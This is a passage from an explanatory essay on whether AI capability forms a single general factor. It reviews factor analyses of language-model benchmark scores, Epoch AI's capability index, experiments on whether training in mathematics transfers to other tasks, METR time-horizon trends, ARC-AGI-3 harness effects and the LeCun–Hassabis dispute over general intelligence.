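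His view of the dangers has changed more. In 2022 he listed mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception, and compared them with fires and drownings, which people reduce by a variety of measures. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admits in his 2026 letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He now wants independent oversight and human control, and names bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints as the serious risks, none of which requires intelligence to be a single quantity. In November he followed the letter with a longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on what he sees as the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

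In reply to the September letter, Alexander wrote that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. He cited studies that found something like *g* in rats, primates and birds, and others that found a common factor in the scores of AI systems. He also cited *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. It is a mock proof that no machine can be larger than a person, because size has many dimensions and a snake can be very long but only a few inches tall. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. The parody is a good reply to the claim that many dimensions make comparison impossible, but it doesn't show that AI will exceed people in every dimension, like the ship, rather than only in some, like the snake.

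Alexander accepts that AI systems are now much better at some tasks than others. He expects that if they keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the tasks they are relatively bad at. He also accepts that progress will level off at some point, but says nobody has a compelling reason to think this will happen just below human level. Nor has anyone given a compelling reason to expect every ability to reach far above human level before it levels off. Suppose people score 50 on two tasks, and a system scores 90 on one and 10 on the other. If it gains 2 points a year on the second task, it will take 20 years to catch up, and if its score there stops at 40, it never will.

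## 2023–2026: do AI test scores rise and fall together?

The common factor in AI systems' scores that Alexander cited is a recent finding. Factor analysis needs many test-takers who have all taken the same tests, and for a long time there were too few capable language models. By 2023 developers had released dozens and run many of them on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with agreed scoring. Researchers could then analyze the models' scores much as Spearman had analyzed schoolchildren's.

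### Three factors or one?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They concluded that three factors described the scores better than one. These factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), together explained 82% of the variance.

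The sample was small for the number of tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistics, though a second method produced nearly the same groups. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.1 and 3.6 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in reasoning scores. The factor may therefore reflect what OpenAI did to InstructGPT more than a general division between abilities.

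Ilić and Gignac studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024). They took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Every correlation between the 12 tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, while *g* usually explains 40 to 50% in people. They had also expected four narrower groups of abilities but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

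They suggest that the correlations are higher partly because models don't get tired and can answer hundreds of questions per test, so luck affects their scores less. They also concede that their tests were narrow. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and nine came from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU. The three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so those tests were almost interchangeable.

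*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all the scores and explained nearly 80% of the variance. The next two emphasised mathematics and programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

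Newer studies mostly agree that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind scores on ten widely used benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but that up to three factors are larger than random data would produce.

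| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with one general and one narrower factor | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal component analysis | Nearly 80% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 75% by one factor |

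The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but it covers only five benchmarks. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of programming, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. This may be weak evidence for the critics, because the paper's minimum sample for a correlation is five models. With five models, an observed 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.87 to 0.89.

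If step 2 of the objection means that no single number can summarise many abilities, it is wrong about language models, whose scores on different tests correlate at least as strongly as people's do. The correlations don't show why the scores rise and fall together, in models or in people.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Comparing AI models from different years is difficult because old models score close to zero on new benchmarks, new models score close to 100% on old ones, and few models are tested on both. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, built an index to get around this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The data included scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark, less than a fifth.

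The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b from three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

- C_m is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, which equals the capability a model needs to score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise around that point.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve. Scores stay near zero while a test is far too hard, climb as capability approaches the test's difficulty, and level off near 100%.

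For WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, Ho and colleagues fix the difficulty at 0 and the slope at 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, has a predicted score of 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, the same formula would give GPT-4 about 6% and GPT-5 about 80%. The same 1.05 difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and about 75 on the harder benchmark.

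A program estimates these capabilities from benchmark scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It needs one benchmark as an anchor because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

The evidence for a single ability is how well one number per model predicts scores, not the existence of the index, since the method assumes that each model has one capability value. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model. Over the whole dataset, the formula accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores, partly because it also accounts for some benchmarks being harder than others. Within a single benchmark, where only the models differ, it accounts for 71% of the variation on average, for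 benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and calls the rescaled results the Epoch Capabilities Index. By June 2026, its *Overview* listed 41 benchmarks in the index.

According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these intervals, as they do for IQ. In support of this objection, Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. We therefore can't tell from the data which curve is right, and a different curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another. This matters for claims that progress is speeding up, but much less for the claim that GPT-5 is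 more capable than GPT-4.

### What remains is "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine what the single number leaves out. The first component captured about half the variance in the scores behind the index, much as *g* does in people's test scores. Only one other component stood out from random noise, and it barely did. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. Five versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had the highest scores on this component, and GPT-5 had the lowest.

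Ho and colleagues had noticed something similar in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI has since calculated separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope but estimating a model's capability from one field alone. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the advantage in software has lasted through most generations. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

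Epoch's article on Claudiness offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers pay to work on each one because customers want them all. The article treats Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

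The contingent world resembles Pinker's car ratings, in which expensive cars have both better engines and better sound systems. It would confirm much of what he and Kelly say about the structure of intelligence, but it would be less reassuring about the future, because abilities would keep rising together for as long as developers could afford to improve them all. Progress would, however, be more vulnerable to a shortage of money or training data, since gains in one field would do little to help another.

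### Holding size and date fixed

If the common factor mainly records how much developers spent, it should shrink when researchers compare models of similar size. The figures that Burnell and colleagues published allow a rough test. Let r be the correlation between two abilities, and let a and b be their correlations with the size of the model. The estimated correlation among models of equal size is then

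(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51. Their correlations with the logarithm of size are 0.70 and 0.51, so the formula gives 0.25.

| Pair of abilities | All 29 models | Estimate at equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Language modelling and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 |

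These estimates are uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the 0.51 is 0.19 to 0.73), but they suggest that size explains at least half of the overlap between these abilities.

The result was different in the larger sample, where Ilić and Gignac found that their general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. If size affects test scores only through that factor, comparing models of equal size lowers the average correlation between tests only from 0.73 to about 0.67. However, the number of parameters is a poor measure of investment, because a developer can also spend more by training a small model on much more text. Ilić and Gignac didn't know how much training text was used for enough of the models, so spending could still explain some of the remaining correlation.

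Ruan and colleagues had a better measure, the amount of computation used in training. They estimated it as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model learned from. They grouped their models into 21 families, each containing models of different sizes from the same developer. Within the families whose training computation they knew, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computation, which explained more than 90% of its variation. So within a family, each tenfold increase in computation raised a model's general score by about the same amount.

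A comparison within one model family is more informative than a correlation across the whole industry, because the developer keeps much the same recipe and mainly makes the model larger or trains it for longer. If general scores still rise, one input has improved many abilities without separate work on each. That counts against a purely contingent world, at least for the models in this study, which developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions. It doesn't show that any of the abilities improved another, and the recipe may already have included plenty of text on every subject in the tests.

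Critics can therefore correctly say that the common factor partly measures computing power. But people who expect superintelligence don't need the factor to be a mental faculty. Their argument would work just as well with an input that anyone can buy and that raises most of the tested abilities at once, as long as adding more of it kept raising them.

Release dates affect the correlations too. In its benchmark data, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that correlations will be higher when benchmarks cover models released over many years, because models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

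An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose all models improve steadily over seven years, and developers differ in how much they emphasise mathematics or vision. If the variance due to date is nine times the variance due to emphasis, the two abilities correlate at 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Restricting the sample to models from a single year reduces the variance due to date to 1/49 of its former size, so the correlation falls to (9/49) / (9/49 + 1), or about 0.16, although the models themselves haven't changed.

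Both figures would be correct, but they have different uses. The 0.9 helps to predict whether models released several years from now will be better than today's at both mathematics and vision. The 0.16 is the relevant figure for someone choosing between two current models who wants to know whether the one that is better at mathematics is also better at vision.

### How the choice of tests shapes the result

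Some of the disagreement between the early studies probably comes from their tests. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of how well models predict raw text, and these formed a separate factor. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be worse at this prediction and better at reasoning. Ilić and Gignac used no tests of that kind, so they couldn't have found the same division. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly attributes conflicting results to studies not meeting the conditions for a good factor analysis, including a sufficiently diverse set of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI systems may require a different one.

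*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad factors such as "language understanding" into several narrower skills. This is compatible with the studies that found one dominant factor, just as the dozens of narrow human abilities Carroll identified are compatible with *g*.

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on particular benchmarks by repeatedly dropping some at random. They estimated progress at 0.55 units a year with all the benchmarks, and between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials, so the trend doesn't depend on one or two popular tests. But dropping tests can't show the effect of adding a very different kind, and they admit that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

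The correlations also depend on the choice of models. All these studies compare language models, most of them built to do many things. The samples don't include AlphaGo Zero or Waymo's driving software, and Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may score low on its index even if it is very capable in its own field. If researchers added a few hundred chess engines and driving systems, the correlations would almost certainly fall. The critics of the 2010s were writing about specialised systems like these, and a common factor among language models doesn't show that the critics were wrong about such systems.

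Factor analysis explains differences between test-takers, so it also can't detect an ability that every system lacks, even if researchers test more models of the same kind. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with scores on other tests. Researchers would have to leave that test out, and the remaining scores could appear to reflect a single ability.

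### Two ways of adding up the same profile

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem in *A Definition of AGI* by choosing their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, whether or not AI systems differ on them. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

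They scored GPT-5 higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains. Mathematics rose from 40% to 100%, and reasoning about new problems from zero to 70%. The scores for retrieving memories and for speed didn't change, and both models scored zero for storing memories. Someone who tested only the seven domains that improved would conclude that everything had risen together.

GPT-5 scores 58% under Hendrycks and colleagues' plain average but 16% under Fourati's geometric mean, which penalises weak domains. Nearly all of this gap also comes from the zero for storing memories. Without that zero, the average of the other nine scores is 64% and their geometric mean is 59%. Fourati's low figure therefore mostly reflects the decision to give a system with no lasting memory very little credit for its other abilities, and is not evidence that GPT-5 was generally uneven.

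That decision can make the same small improvement look like almost no progress or like a breakthrough. Suppose the next model is identical to GPT-5, except that it scores 10% instead of zero for storing memories. The average would rise from 58% to 59%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 50%.

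## 2017–2026: does getting better at one task improve others?

Since 2025, several groups have directly tested whether training a language model on one subject, such as mathematics, improves its performance on others. The results are mixed. A system from 2017 shows that "generalise" can mean two things here.

### One algorithm, three networks

In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaZero, a more general version of the Go program that Yudkowsky had used as his favourite counterexample. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, a search explores the suggestions, and the network learns from the outcomes of the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion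 chess program, after four hours of training, and a champion shogi program after less than two. When fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72.

The settings were almost identical for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, starting from random numbers. The chess network couldn't play Go, or even take a Go position as input, because each game had its own way of encoding the board.

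AlphaZero was a general method that produced three narrow systems, one each for chess, shogi and Go. A better way of searching might have improved all three, while another million games of chess would have improved only the chess network. A critic in 2017 would have been right that a network's progress at chess was not progress at Go, but the same method could produce a strong player of either game. The method worked only for games that a computer could simulate and that had clear results.

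AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, so more training in chess could not affect its play at Go. A language model uses the same weights, or parameters, for every task, including translation, programming and medical questions. Developers first train the model to predict text of every sort, then train it further in particular skills, such as holding a conversation or solving hard mathematics problems. Because the tasks share weights, training on one can improve or worsen performance on all the others.

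### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating examples. The examples were solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the answer was right.

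The table gives average scores, in per cent, on three groups of four tests.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions and recognising false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The published table gives 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

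Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy trained by imitation lost more than half its score on the last group of tests, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all three groups of tests. Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning changes a model less, strengthening things it already does sometimes, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's way of writing. They compared each copy's word preferences with the original's and found that reinforcement learning had mostly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation had shifted many words unrelated to the task.

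The gain in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of it comes from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same model on the same benchmark before any training. The model could probably plan quite well from the start, and training may have taught it to present its answers in a form the test could score. On the other three tests in that row, reinforcement learning produced an average gain of 9.5 points, and imitation produced less than 1. So the transfer looks real, but it is much smaller than the 26-point gain in mathematics.

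The planning test also distorts the "transferability index" that Huan and colleagues use to compare models. They divide a model's average percentage gain on other tests by its average percentage gain in mathematics, and count any positive number as transfer. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without long reasoning, scored +741.5 for transfer to other kinds of reasoning, even though it had become worse at coding and medical questions. The index was so high because the copy's planning score had risen from 10.7 to 69.3, a gain of nearly 550%, while its mathematics had improved only a little.

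### The same problems, a different model

Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the same mathematics problems, using the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Here are some of the scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
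| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. But the same practice made Qwen better at planning and worse with tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Huan and colleagues' Qwen gained 0.8 points on following instructions, while the Qwen in this study lost 6.6, even though both studies used the same starting model and the same problems. Knowing only that a model has improved at mathematics isn't enough to safely predict whether it will be better or worse at other tasks.

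Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by one mechanism. They assume that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that training mostly changes which strategies it picks. Suppose a model can either derive a formula or try every case, and picks each half the time. Practice at mathematics rewards the formula until the model picks it 90% of the time, which raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of 9. On another task, the odds change by that factor raised to the power c, where c measures how much the two tasks overlap in the network's internal description of them. If c is 0.5, the factor is √9 = 3, so the odds on the other task rise from 1:1 to 3:1 and the model picks the formula 75% of the time.

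If only the formula works there, and the model carries out its strategies correctly, its success rate rises from 50% to 75%. If only trying every case works, the rate falls to 25%. The similarity between two tasks therefore determines how strongly a habit carries over, but the habit may make the model worse at the second task. The same was true of the searcher with three boxes, whose rule helped when boxes 1 and 2 matched and did equal harm when they differed.

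To check whether training changes strategies, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen, before and after its mathematical training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that did not appear in the 16 earlier answers to the same question, though the model might have produced it before the training if they had collected more answers.

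### Learning a skill or using one already there

If training mainly changes which answers a model picks, some apparent transfer may come from better use of abilities it already had. Before any special training, the Qwen model solved 73% of the MATH500 problems on the first attempt and 98% within 1,024 attempts. Some of the later successes may be lucky guesses, but the model seems to have already had most of the mathematics it needed.

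In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a smaller Qwen model gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever of four subjects it practised. Puzzles are unlikely to teach algebra, so the model had probably learned algebra from its original training text, and any practice at careful reasoning made it apply what it knew. Its skill at logic and puzzles improved mainly when it practised those subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar division. Mathematics, coding and science gained from practice in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables gained little. The paper attributes this to how well the original training text covers each subject.

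Better access to old abilities doesn't explain all of the improvement. On BoxNet, a task that the Qwen model rarely solved before mathematical training, Cheng and colleagues found that this training raised the success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Whether a model learned a new ability or merely started using an old one hardly matters to a user, but it matters a lot for forecasting, because a developer can only bring out as much ability as earlier training put in.

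### From mathematics to law, and from chores to shopping

The evidence conflicts even for mathematics and programming, which have a lot in common and so should transfer easily to each other. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on either one improved performance on the other. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse.

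Law and medicine are a harder test of whether gains carry over to other fields. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public models that had gone through reinforcement learning with their earlier versions on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the fields they had practised and lost 3.19 in the others. Results outside the practised fields ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and six of the 18 models improved there. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in coding, but lost 0.27 on tests of legal, financial, medical and general knowledge.

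Because those 18 models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model with the same settings. They trained one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 coding problems, and one on 40,000 questions that required knowledge of other subjects. Outside its own field, none of the copies improved significantly, and the first two got significantly worse. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training with a different model, from Meta's Llama family, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere, so the null result doesn't hold for every model.

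They attribute the difference to the structure of reasoning, which follows fixed logical steps in mathematics and code but not in law. Another, simpler reason may be that legal questions depend on facts, such as the rules of contract law, that a model can't work out by reasoning better.

Transfer is also weak in agents, which take many actions in a row instead of answering one question. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models separately in each of five simulated environments: a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid of rooms. Over the ten runs, the average gain was 46 points in the training environment and 3.4 in the other four. Training on household tasks raised the smaller model's score on those tasks from 13% to 92%, but its shopping score only from 15% to 22%. Training in the grid lowered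 the larger model's shopping score from 29% to 10%.

Within a single environment, skills carried over well. After the larger model was trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17% to 78%. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer between environments to differences in the knowledge required, what the agent sees and the actions it can take.

Other experiments found wider effects. Models trained on games in *REASONING GYM* (2025) improved by 21.8% at algebra, despite doing poorly at the games. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. Training it only on command-line sessions raised its score by 14.2 points on those sessions, 11.5 on software repair and 11.8 on web search. The paper presents this as evidence of general knowledge about how environments behave. But the gains appeared within the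 first ten training steps, so the training may also have brought out knowledge that was already in the model.

All these experiments used models that were small by the standards of leading companies and had already learned from a vast range of text. The results therefore concern a late and narrow stage of training, and don't show how much a model's reading in one subject helped with another at the start. Larger models may not show more transfer at the late stage, however. Among the public models that came in several sizes, Hu and colleagues found that the larger versions gained more in their own fields without a matching gain elsewhere.

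A developer who wants a broad system can respond to weak transfer by training it on more kinds of task. Xi and colleagues found that training on a mix of environments gave good results overall, and that training on them one after another caused little forgetting. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents on tasks that span several environments, and they improved even at combinations they had never practised. But when Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training, Qwen improved further at coding and planning but got even worse at using tools and following instructions.

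### Where growth rates agree and levels don't

If skills rarely spread far from the task practised, progress might be confined to a few fields. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, looked for signs of this in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A system's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The paper estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's driving software.

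| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Suppose the horizon for computer use is one-fiftieth of the horizon for software, and both double every four months. The ratio between them will stay the same, but computer use will reach any given level less than two years after software does, because a 50-fold increase takes fewer than six doublings. Driving has improved more slowly. In 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while Tesla's figure only doubles, so the ratio between them grows 16-fold and the profile becomes more uneven.

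METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It warns that the estimates are noisy and that researchers may design benchmarks mostly for fields where they expect progress. The benchmarks also leave out the main skills of managers and nurses. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across valuable tasks.

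Tesla trained its driving software separately from any chatbot, so these trends aren't evidence of transfer. Developers may have worked on every field at once, as in the "contingent" world that Epoch AI described. The trends may still be enough for predicting what AI systems will be able to do in five years.

### How uneven the profile is in 2026

By the summer of 2026, leading models were solving research problems in mathematics but failing at unfamiliar computer games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules a system has to discover by playing.

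But a score like this also depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what the model sees and what it can keep from earlier steps. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The definitions come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* and the results from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost |
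|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations compacted | 99.9% | $19,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gain in a short time. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none.

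So part of this gap came from a shortage of memory, which engineers could fix without changing the model's weights. The rest of the gain came from a better model. Without details of how OpenAI trained Astra, outsiders can't tell whether skill at mathematics helped with the games or whether OpenAI had trained it on similar ones.

Long office jobs reveal a different kind of unevenness. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 complete pieces of professional work, in which they must carry information from one program to another. The jobs take people a median of about 1.6 hours. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that one of the benchmark's two scores gives credit for partly finished work, while the other counts only jobs that are completely right.

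An agent's partial score can be much higher than the share of jobs it completes. If a job has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, its average partial score is 90%, but it completes only about 35% of jobs. At 99% per requirement, it completes about 90%. An agent that fails most jobs may therefore not be missing any particular ability, and a modest gain in reliability could make it useful quite suddenly. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the failures in OSWorld 2.0 involve skills like keeping track of constraints and checking the result, which matter in almost every job.

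### The sceptical reading

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from such gaps. She says that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI systems. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple took a school problem about how many kiwis a boy picks over three days and added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. The addition doesn't affect the total, but several AI models did much worse on problems altered in this way. She concludes that if AI systems have internal models of the world, those models are not like ours.

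This is compatible with the high correlations between benchmark scores, because those correlations compare averages over many questions, and a model can have a high average while failing on questions that no person would expect it to miss. Someone can rely on the averages to choose between two models, but the averages don't show which mistakes a model will make, and anyone who lets a model handle payments unchecked needs to know that.

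The kiwi problem is weaker evidence about present systems, because the Apple results that Mitchell cites date from 2025 or earlier and she doesn't report how newer models do on it. Her general warning resembles Brooks's point that performance on one task is a poor guide to wider competence. It is better supported, because the two experiments with Qwen gave conflicting results about instructions.

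The usual reply, which Alexander also made to Pinker, is that a system with uneven abilities can still improve in all of them. METR's trends support this for the fields that METR could measure. However, the experiments suggest that practice in one field will seldom be enough to improve weak abilities in distant fields. A model that becomes excellent at mathematics may be no better at law than before. This weakens arguments that rely on improvement in one skill to improve the others, such as Chalmers's suggestion that reasoning abilities would grow along with skill at programming.

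The claim that "narrow progress does not generalise" is therefore mostly right about further training on one kind of task, at least when other tasks require different facts or strategies. It fails as a forecast that AI systems will stay narrow, because a developer can train one model in many fields and improve it in each. The model needs suitable practice in every field, which is far easier to supply in some fields than in others. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, whereas a manager may wait a year to learn whether a decision was good. Critics who expect AI to remain narrow would need to show that developers can't find a way to train it for work with such slow feedback.

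## 2025–2026: the renewed dispute over whether general intelligence exists

In 2017, Kelly and Chollet denied that even people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about the same question in December 2025. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was about to leave Meta. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero.

### LeCun against Hassabis

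The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes LeCun as saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, at which "we suck" because we don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

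Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". A universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He called a system "general" if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models qualify because they are "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure any computer can. On chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the 747.

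The Decoder calls this an accusation of "category error", so for once it was a defender of general intelligence who made the charge.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about machines than about terminology. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" to AGI because using it requires no assumption about human intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Hassabis had called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

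So LeCun's position doesn't give much support to the view that superintelligence is a confused idea. He is calm about it because, he says, being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate, and because he expects people to remain the "boss" of machines that solve problems better than they do. Neither claim depends on whether intelligence is one quantity.

### How many functions can a brain compute?

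Years before this exchange, LeCun had supported his view of human intelligence with a calculation about the eye:

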